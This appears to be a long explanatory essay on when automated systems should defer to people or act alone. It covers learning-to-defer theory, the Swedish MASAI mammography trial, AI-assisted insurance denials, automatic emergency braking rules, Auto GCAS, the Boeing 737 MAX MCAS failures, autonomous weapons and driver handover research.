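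In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag prove that, to minimise errors, software should defer to a person only when the person is at least as likely to be right. If the software has a 70% chance of being right about a mole and the doctor has a 60% chance, the software should keep the case, even though a rule requiring 90% confidence would send it to the doctor. The comparison can also include the cost of the doctor's time.

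One training method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. The model learns from past cases that include both the expert's decision and the correct answer, so a simple model can be fitted mainly to the cases that people handle badly. The method depends on records of people's decisions, which may become misleading when the staff or their workload changes.

### A worked example with 10,000 requests

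Suppose a health insurer receives 10,000 requests to cover treatment, of which 8,000 are clear and 2,000 are hard. Its software gets 2% of the clear requests and 20% of the hard ones wrong. People get 5% of the clear requests and 10% of the hard ones wrong.

| Who decides | Errors on clear requests | Errors on hard requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 160 | 400 | 560 |
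| People decide everything | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| People decide the hard requests | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| People decide the hard requests after seeing the software's answer | 160 | 320 | 480 |

Deferral makes 200 fewer errors than the software alone, and people have to read only a fifth of the requests.

The last row shows the case where seeing the software's answer raises people's error rate on hard requests from 10% to 16%. This could happen even if the answer usually helps. The software answers 1,600 of the 2,000 hard requests correctly, and people who see its answers might get only 5% of those wrong, or 80. But if they also get 60% of the other 400 wrong, or 240, they make 320 errors in total.

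Experiments suggest that hiding an AI's unreliable predictions is a partial remedy. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. On the decisions where the AI was unreliable, clinicians were right 62% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its mostly wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" restored only part of the lost accuracy. It also made clinicians more likely to leave out a treatment the patient needed.

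Clinicians may have interpreted the absence of an AI prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. The experiment also made deferral look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, while real software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues had people look for animals in wildlife photographs that were difficult for an AI. People did significantly better when they knew the AI had deferred but didn't see its answer. The AI was wrong about half of the photographs in the test, so its answers were unusually unreliable. Still, the safest design is probably to tell people why a case needs their judgement, for example because a test result is missing,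 and to show them the software's answer only after they have made a first judgement.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from a real deployment comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening.

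In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas. The software never cleared a woman or recalled her for more tests by itself, so the trial tested a rule for allocating radiologists' attention.

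| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

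*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Recalls rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. They were the trial's main outcome because extra detections are less valuable if screening still misses the cancers that matter most. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit in advance, so the trial shows that AI-supported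 screening was not much worse on this measure, but it does not show that it was better.

The trial can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of the marks and scores that radiologists saw. A single unaided reading is unlikely to find more cancers than a double reading, so the extra detections probably came from the marks and scores, while the sorting saved the time. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. All the readings took place at one centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced.

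An interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows how well the scores sorted the cases:

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Finding one cancer among the lowest-scoring mammograms took about 100 hours, at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Letting the software clear those mammograms alone would have removed roughly two thirds of the remaining readings, but could have missed up to six of the 244 cancers. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a British modelling study, finds that replacing both readers with AI would probably be the most cost-effective choice. Keeping both readers and adding AI produced the largest health gain, but not enough to justify the cost. These results are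 projections, and the model's assumed gains in accuracy may shrink in routine use.

Software that reads only images would also miss the symptoms women report. Of the 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 whom radiologists recalled, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A screening service that automated decisions on low-scoring cases would need to send any woman with symptoms to a person, whatever her score.

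Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using the method. England launched a larger trial at 30 sites in November 2026, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### How deferral fails

The software may report high confidence in a wrong answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, which in practice they always do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied quiz matches in which experts worked with AI agents. When an expert and the AI disagreed, which is when guidance would be most useful, the AI's reported confidence was little better than chance as a guide to which of them was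 right.

Suppose the insurer's software wrongly treats 500 of the 2,000 hard requests as clear. It gets 100 of them wrong, whereas people would have got 50 wrong, so total errors rise from 360 to 410. Checking the deferred cases would not reveal this, because the extra errors are among the requests that no person sees. The insurer also has to check a random sample of the automatic decisions. The sample must be fairly large, since 500 checks would turn up about 15 errors instead of the expected ten, a difference that could easily be chance.

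Such checks can also set the initial threshold. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) have experts judge a selection of outputs before deployment, then choose the rule that automates the most work while statistically guaranteeing a maximum error rate. In their tests, simply releasing answers with consistently high scores either broke the 5% error limit or automated at most 1.3% of tasks. A small sample is enough for a loose limit. If experts check 59 randomly chosen automatic decisions and find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. For a 1% limit, it would need 299 checks without an error.

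Unfamiliar cases are a common cause of false confidence. A model trained before a new drug existed may match a request for it to an older drug and give a confident answer. A separate check should send requests that look unlike the training data to a person, even when the model's confidence is high. There should also be a rule for cases where the model produces no output. In the interim MASAI analysis, the software failed to score 306 mammograms, and the trial's procedure was to give such cases the standard reading.

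Software updates can also change which cases a threshold selects. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a clinic that updated to version 2.1 and kept the same threshold would sort cases differently from the trial.

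Too many deferred cases can overload the reviewers. If each hard request takes half an hour, 2,000 of them take 1,000 hours. If a new treatment doubles the number of hard requests and the insurer hires no more reviewers, they have 15 minutes for each. Once their error rate on these requests passes 20%, the software would do better alone. Bondi and colleagues' rule caps the share of cases that the software can defer, which protects the reviewers but leaves some doubtful cases with the software. Limited reviewer time should go to the cases where a person would improve the result most, which may not be the ones where the software is least confident.

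Deferral can treat groups unequally even if it lowers the total number of errors. A model with little data about a minority may be less confident about its members and send more of them to review. If review adds ten days and the software defers 10% of one group and 40% of another, deferral adds an average of one day for the first group and four for the second. Whether the second group also gets better decisions depends on the reviewers. Madras and colleagues argue that software should defer less often on a group if reviewers are more biased against it than the software is. An insurer therefore needs to compare groups' final error rates and waiting times as well as their deferral rates.

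### Why denials need more protection than approvals

The worked example counts every error equally, but a wrong denial of treatment can do far more harm than a wrong approval. Using two thresholds can account for this difference. Madras and colleagues describe a model that decides "no" below one score and "yes" above another, and refers the cases in between to a person.

Let q be the probability that a treatment is medically necessary. If a reviewer would almost always reach the right answer, the insurer should

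- approve automatically when (1 − q) × the cost of a wrong approval is less than the cost of review
- deny automatically when q × the cost of a wrong denial is less than the cost of review
- send every other request to a person.

Suppose review costs $50, a wrong approval wastes $1,000 and a wrong denial does $50,000 of harm to the patient. The software can then approve when q is above 95%, but can deny only when q is below 0.1%. Few models can justify 99.9% certainty about an individual patient, so in practice a person should review every denial on medical grounds.

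The insurer may not reach this conclusion on its own, because the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong denial. If a wrong denial costs the company only $500 in complaints and appeals, it could justify automatic denial on its own costs whenever q is below 10%. Nearly one in ten patients just below that threshold would need the treatment.

Automatic approvals can also do harm, because they can lead to unnecessary operations or higher premiums. But the insurer has a strong interest in finding those mistakes, and it can check a sample of approvals and tighten the upper threshold.

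### Denials in US health insurance

American law has moved towards this asymmetry. Federal rules that took effect in 2024 require Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public insurance for older people, to have a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise review any denial based on medical necessity before issuing it. The rules don't require the same review for approvals. A California law in force since January 2025 similarly allows only licensed professionals to deny, delay or change care on these grounds, and bars AI tools from doing so.

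Requiring a person to sign a decision doesn't guarantee that they review it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims as mismatches between diagnosis and treatment, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine procedures. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a regulator could learn more from how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they reverse the software than from a signature.

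The best-known lawsuit is Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, which patients' families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut off nursing care for older patients, overriding their doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, but not those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith.

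The families also allege that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Even if that is true, the error rate across all denials could be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But appeals can't replace review before a denial, because most denials are never appealed. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage plans' denials of advance approval in 2023, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 10% of all denials. If even a fifth of the unappealed denials were wrong, those errors would outnumber the reversed denials by almost two to one.

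If the software approves all the easy requests and sends every possible denial to a person, reviewers know that each request they see has failed to win automatic approval, and they may treat this as evidence against the patient. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment became more likely to withhold needed treatment when the software merely abstained from giving an opinion. An insurer could reduce this effect by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, without telling reviewers which ones they are. The reviewers' decisions on those requests would also serve as the sample check on automatic approvals. If a reviewer rejects one of them, the insurer should still pay for the treatment unless a second reviewer agrees that it is unnecessary.

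## Life-critical systems: functions too fast for human approval

Some life-critical functions must act too quickly for a person to approve them first, whereas an insurer can hold a treatment request until a doctor has time to read it. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice a danger and press the brake travels about 21 metres before the car starts to slow.

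Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car that needs 12 metres to stop once the brakes are on. By the time the driver brakes, only four metres are left, and the car hits the child at about 40 km/h. Software that reacts in half a second stops the car six metres short of the child. If the software needed the driver's approval first, the car would reach the child before the brakes came on.

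Airbags leave even less time, because they have to inflate within about a twentieth of a second. Implanted defibrillators must act alone because patients usually pass out within seconds when the heart quivers instead of pumping, and there may be nobody else in the room to approve the shock. The chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% with each minute without a shock.

People therefore control these functions in advance, through specification, testing, certification and narrow triggers. Afterwards, they study recorded data, change the settings and recall faulty products.

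The doctor sets the heart rate that triggers a defibrillator's treatment and how long that rate must last. A harmless fast rhythm can also cross the threshold and cause a painful, unnecessary shock. The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, compared settings in 1,500 patients. Raising the threshold from 170 to 200 beats a minute made the devices act less often, and it cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. Doctors can also read the device's record of each episode, and holding a magnet over most models suspends the shocks.

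### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system monitors the road with a camera, radar or both. Its software estimates the time to a collision from the distance to an object and how fast the car is approaching it. The system normally warns the driver first. If the driver does nothing, it brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds force. It releases the brakes once the danger has passed, and many cars also release them when the driver steers sharply or fully presses the accelerator.

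The best evidence of its benefits comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government. It linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with the system had 49.1% fewer crashes in which they struck the vehicle in front, and 55.3% fewer such crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. The reduction was 53% for newer versions and 44% for older ones. The researchers knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on, so the benefit of leaving it on may be larger.

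Pedestrians and cyclists benefited much less. Cars with pedestrian braking had 8.5% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, below the 25 to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes that a US insurance industry institute estimated in 2022. Darkness may be part of the reason, since 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

The main danger is braking for no reason. If the software assesses the road ten times a second, it makes 36,000 assessments an hour. Even if only one in a million were a false alarm, the car would brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Designers can make false alarms rarer by having the software wait for several consecutive detections or for the camera and radar to agree, but waiting leaves less distance in which to stop.

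### The US braking rule

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets these main requirements:

- The system must work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians.
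- In track tests, the car must avoid touching the vehicle or dummy in every run. The test speeds go up to 80 km/h when the driver doesn't brake, and the pedestrian tests include darkness.
- In two false-alarm tests, the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, which slows a car by about 9 km/h each second.
- A warning light must tell the driver when the system isn't working.

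Manufacturers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn off automatic emergency braking, except in police vehicles. The system may turn itself off when the car is towing a trailer or carrying a snowplough, but it must normally come back on each time the driver starts the car. Several manufacturers wanted an off switch like the one that European rules permit. NHTSA replied that nobody had shown a safety need for it and that it would leave pedestrians less protected.

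The rule doesn't specify what the system must do if the driver tries to steer around the obstacle. Honda and others warned that braking early enough to avoid all contact could interfere with a swerve. NHTSA doubted that swerving is usually safer, since it requires an empty lane and a skilled driver. That is a fair judgement about most drivers, but each manufacturer must still decide when steering should cancel the braking.

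The false-alarm tests are the rule's weakest part. NHTSA concedes they are "by no means comprehensive", and a manufacturer could tune its software to pass the two test scenes, which are known in advance. NHTSA considered requiring cars to record every automatic intervention that cut their speed by more than 20 km/h, but decided against it. Such records would have shown investigators how often cars brake unnecessarily on real roads.

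A separate rule helps only partly. According to NHTSA, it requires a car's event data recorder to capture the 20 seconds before a crash at ten readings a second, up from 5 seconds at two readings a second. But a false activation that doesn't lead to a crash may leave no record. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) proposes to delay this change by a year, to September 2028.

Recalls can work quickly when a fault is obvious. In October 2021 a software update that Tesla sent to its cars remotely caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. Tesla sent out a correction the same way within days and recalled 11,704 cars.

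The braking rule may now be delayed. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline to September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the industry's main trade group had already challenged the rule in court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

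NHTSA was probably too optimistic in 2024. It relied partly on one car, out of six 2023 models, that had passed each of the tests with a vehicle ahead at least once, although the rule requires a car to pass every time. But NHTSA had also estimated that the rule would save 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to up to about 700 more deaths, though fewer if many cars meet the standard early. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary. NHTSA could compromise by keeping the 2029 deadline for the speeds and lighting that current cars handle well and postponing only the hardest tests.

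### Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS.

The software compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. When any further delay would bring that path too close to the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

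A system that acts by itself can wait longer than one that only warns. A jet diving at 200 metres a second falls 300 metres in the 1.5 seconds a pilot might take to respond, so a warning would have to sound at least 300 metres above the height where an automatic recovery must begin. A pilot on a low attack run may plan to pull up below the warning height, and would hear many needless warnings. The system's programme manager said in Air Force Magazine that in one early save, during a steep strafing attack, it acted "at the very last possible second".

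The designers ranked preventing crashes below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because pilots who found the system a nuisance would stop using it. Air Combat Command says the system must therefore activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. According to Defence Blog, the pilot doesn't have to do anything to get this protection but can override it. Unconscious pilots need the protection most, and the override doesn't weaken it for them because they can't use it.

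Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Counts like this can be too high, because some of the pilots might have recovered by themselves. That is very unlikely in the case Air & Space Forces Magazine describes, in which a pilot from an allied country passed out during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying into the ground. If so, it could prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, but this is an estimate, not a measured fall in deaths.

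### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also moved an aircraft's controls without the pilots' approval. The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air triggered the system.

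The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single faulty reading could activate it. Each activation could tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees, roughly half of its remaining range, over about ten seconds. If the pilots corrected the tilt with the switches on their control columns, MCAS could start again five seconds later, and it could do so any number of times.

Shneiderman notes that Boeing's designers believed the system couldn't fail, so the manual didn't describe it. Boeing expected pilots to treat an unwanted activation like an older fault, a runaway tail motor, and switch off the motor's power. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed they would respond within four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

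On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The pilots corrected the automatic nose-down commands more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the previous day and survived because they found the right override in time, switching off the motor that moves the stabilizer.

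After the crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of the procedure, and airlines kept flying the aircraft. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel that adjusts the tail against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

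MCAS was slow compared with an airbag or emergency braking, so lack of time didn't justify hiding it from the pilots. Boeing was relying on them as its main safeguard, and people can't be a safeguard against a system they don't know about. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020 after requiring these changes:

| Design rule | Original aircraft | Required change |
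|---|---|---|
| Confirm the danger with independent sensors | One sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree |
| Limit what the system can do | It could push the nose down repeatedly | It acts once per event, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column |
| Tell pilots when a sensor is faulty | The disagreement alert didn't work on most aircraft | The alert works on every aircraft |
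| Explain the system and practise overriding it | The manual left it out, and pilots had no training on it | Manuals describe it, and pilots train in a simulator |

Certification had failed as well. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and orders a review of assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. When people can't check a system's actions in flight, their control depends on regulators knowing what it does.

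### Weapons that fire without live supervision

Shneiderman puts defensive weapons in the same rapid-action group as airbags. A ship or base under missile attack may have only seconds to fire back. Unlike an airbag, the weapon may kill the wrong people if it misidentifies its target, so people have long disputed whether it is enough for humans to exercise control beforehand.

Wood (2026), a philosopher, argues that humans can control even weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who understands this can keep it away from farms and building sites, use it at night, limit its range and running time, and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Within these limits, the weapon carries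 out a decision the commander has already made.

Wood's argument applies only if the people who use the weapon understand its limitations and act in good faith, and the weapon does not learn new behaviour in the field. He also warns that automation bias may leave people with less control when they approve targets one at a time on a computer's advice.

Opponents argue that a person must judge each attack. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that people "should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. An autonomous weapon can't do this if a school bus breaks down beside its target or a tank crew tries to surrender after launch.

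Wood replies that requiring human control over each attack would rule out missile defences that few people object to, and would cast doubt on mines and long-range artillery. This is a good reply for missile defence, where a person has no time to add anything, but a much weaker one for a weapon that spends an hour searching for tanks, where a person might have time to look at each target.

The length of the search also affects how much limits set in advance can guarantee. If a bulldozer enters the area once every ten hours on average, the chance of one arriving during a five-minute search is below 1%, but during a one-hour search it is almost 10%.

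The dispute is partly about what "control" means. Wood holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun, but uses that control negligently. Control in this sense establishes who is responsible for a death, and Wood accepts that a weapon can be under human control and still be wrong to use. Human Rights Watch wants control that prevents wrongful deaths, and limits set in advance provide that only when they are tight enough for the place and time.

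Two shootdowns by American Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how both kinds of control can fail. In March a battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and approved the launch. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), that battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and it fired when the crew obeyed an order to make the launchers ready.

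Shneiderman cites both shootings as disasters of excessive autonomy, but people made the final decision in the first, so the description fits the second better. Britain's inquiry into the Tornado found that the criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles covered types from all over the world and should have been much narrower for Iraq. It also criticised the Patriot crew's training, which hadn't prepared them to spot false alarms. As Wood's argument suggests, better limits set beforehand would probably have saved the Tornado, which was shot down even though the crew had a minute to decide.

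The two errors also support different rules for different targets. Iraq fired ballistic missiles during the invasion, but its air force stayed on the ground, so almost any aircraft a battery detected was friendly. The rules could have let a battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles but required separate confirmation, such as a call to air controllers, before it fired at anything that might be an aircraft.

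## Life-critical systems: human supervisors, handover and remote help

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to catch the software's mistake but did not catch it. Supervisors in power stations, cockpits and cars have a similar job. They watch a system that rarely fails and have to act quickly and well when it does.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why supervising an automated system is so hard. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These often include rare emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job.

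Operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator moves an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

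Understanding the state of a plant takes time too. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without this preparation.

Human supervisors find it hard to keep watching an automated system. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

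Her remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops and how easily the process can be stopped. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators can keep their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising in a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

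### What happens when automation fails

Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment, but later experiments mostly support its argument. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. In routine work, people and machines together did better as automation increased, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more automation did worse (−0.34).

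Six experiments compared software that only gathers or analyses information with software that also chooses or carries out the action. The pattern was stronger in these experiments, with correlations of 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. This suggests that supervisors stay better prepared if they still choose the action, but the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. The correlations also show the direction of the effect but not its size, and most of the participants were students.

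Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can be used to predict performance in complex workplaces. An experiment they published in 2020, with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator, didn't show the trade-off. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens defends the trade-off model, arguing that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some of the criticism. Wickens helped create the four-stage model of automation that the trade-off model builds on.

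Evidence from driving is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found many more glances away from the road when the automation was on, while others did not. The trade-off is probably real but avoidable, at least for trained professionals who practise handling failures. Most car owners lack this training, so the experiments with students may be a better guide to how they behave.

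### Five steps from alert to action

A handover is the transfer of an active task from machine to person. Suppose a car is driving itself at 110 km/h towards a closed lane while its driver reads email. Five things have to go right:

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The car recognises the problem and sounds a warning | The software takes the closed lane for an open one |
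| Attention | The driver looks up at the road | The driver is asleep or finishes the sentence first |
| Understanding | The driver sees the cones and works out where other vehicles are | The driver misses a motorcycle in the next lane |
| Decision | The driver chooses to brake or change lanes | The driver hesitates, or chooses the occupied lane |
| Action | The driver brakes and steers smoothly | The driver is out of practice and steers too sharply |

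Researchers usually measure the time from the alert to the driver's first braking or steering. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a handover in the same experiment.

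Many of these experiments staged emergencies, which make people hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take as long as they liked to take back control, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading.

At 110 km/h a car travels about 153 metres in 5 seconds and 785 metres in 25.7 seconds. Even then the driver may not be fully in control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a handover. A car at this speed travels more than a kilometre in that time.

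### Three arrangements for the driver

Carmakers can deal with these delays in three main ways. They can have the driver watch constantly, have the driver resume driving when the car alerts them, or do without a driver.

| | Driver watches constantly | Driver returns on request | No driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to notice a problem | The driver | The car | The car |
| Time for a handover | Whatever the hazard leaves | Usually at least ten seconds | None needed |
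| If the person does nothing | The car may crash | The car slows down and stops | The car stops and asks for remote help |
| Main weakness | Attention fades | Some drivers respond late | The car may miss a problem or stop in a bad place |
| Example | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot | Waymo's robotaxis |

**Constant watching** is the hardest of the three for people, because the driver may have to notice the software's mistake without an alert, and in an emergency may have only a second or two to do it. Paid supervisors fail at this too. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

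Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The clearest evidence on how well Tesla keeps drivers attentive comes from its older Autopilot feature. By April 2024, NHTSA had identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla using Autopilot hit something in front of it and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thirteen of the crashes were fatal. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

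NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little. In December 2023 Tesla had recalled more than two million cars to add stronger warnings. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was enough, because crashes had continued and drivers could easily reverse part of the change. These findings show that many drivers had time to act but didn't. They don't show how often supervision works, because drivers who take over in time to avoid a crash don't appear in crash reports.

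Other partly automated driving systems have the same problem as Tesla's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that US insurers fund, warns that the monotony of supervising these systems can tire drivers and make them less attentive, and that many drivers trust the systems too much. In 2024 the institute rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems and gave 11 of the systems a rating of poor. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better safeguard than a steering-wheel sensor, which a driver can satisfy by resting a hand on the wheel. But the camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

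**Returning on request** lets the driver look away until the car asks them to take over. UN Regulation 157, which applies in the EU and many other countries, requires such a car to check that the driver is available. If the driver doesn't respond to a request, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 110 km/h, it travels 306 metres in that time, so handing over to the driver works for problems that can be predicted, such as the end of the stretch of motorway where the system works. The car itself has to deal with sudden hazards, such as a ladder falling off a lorry.

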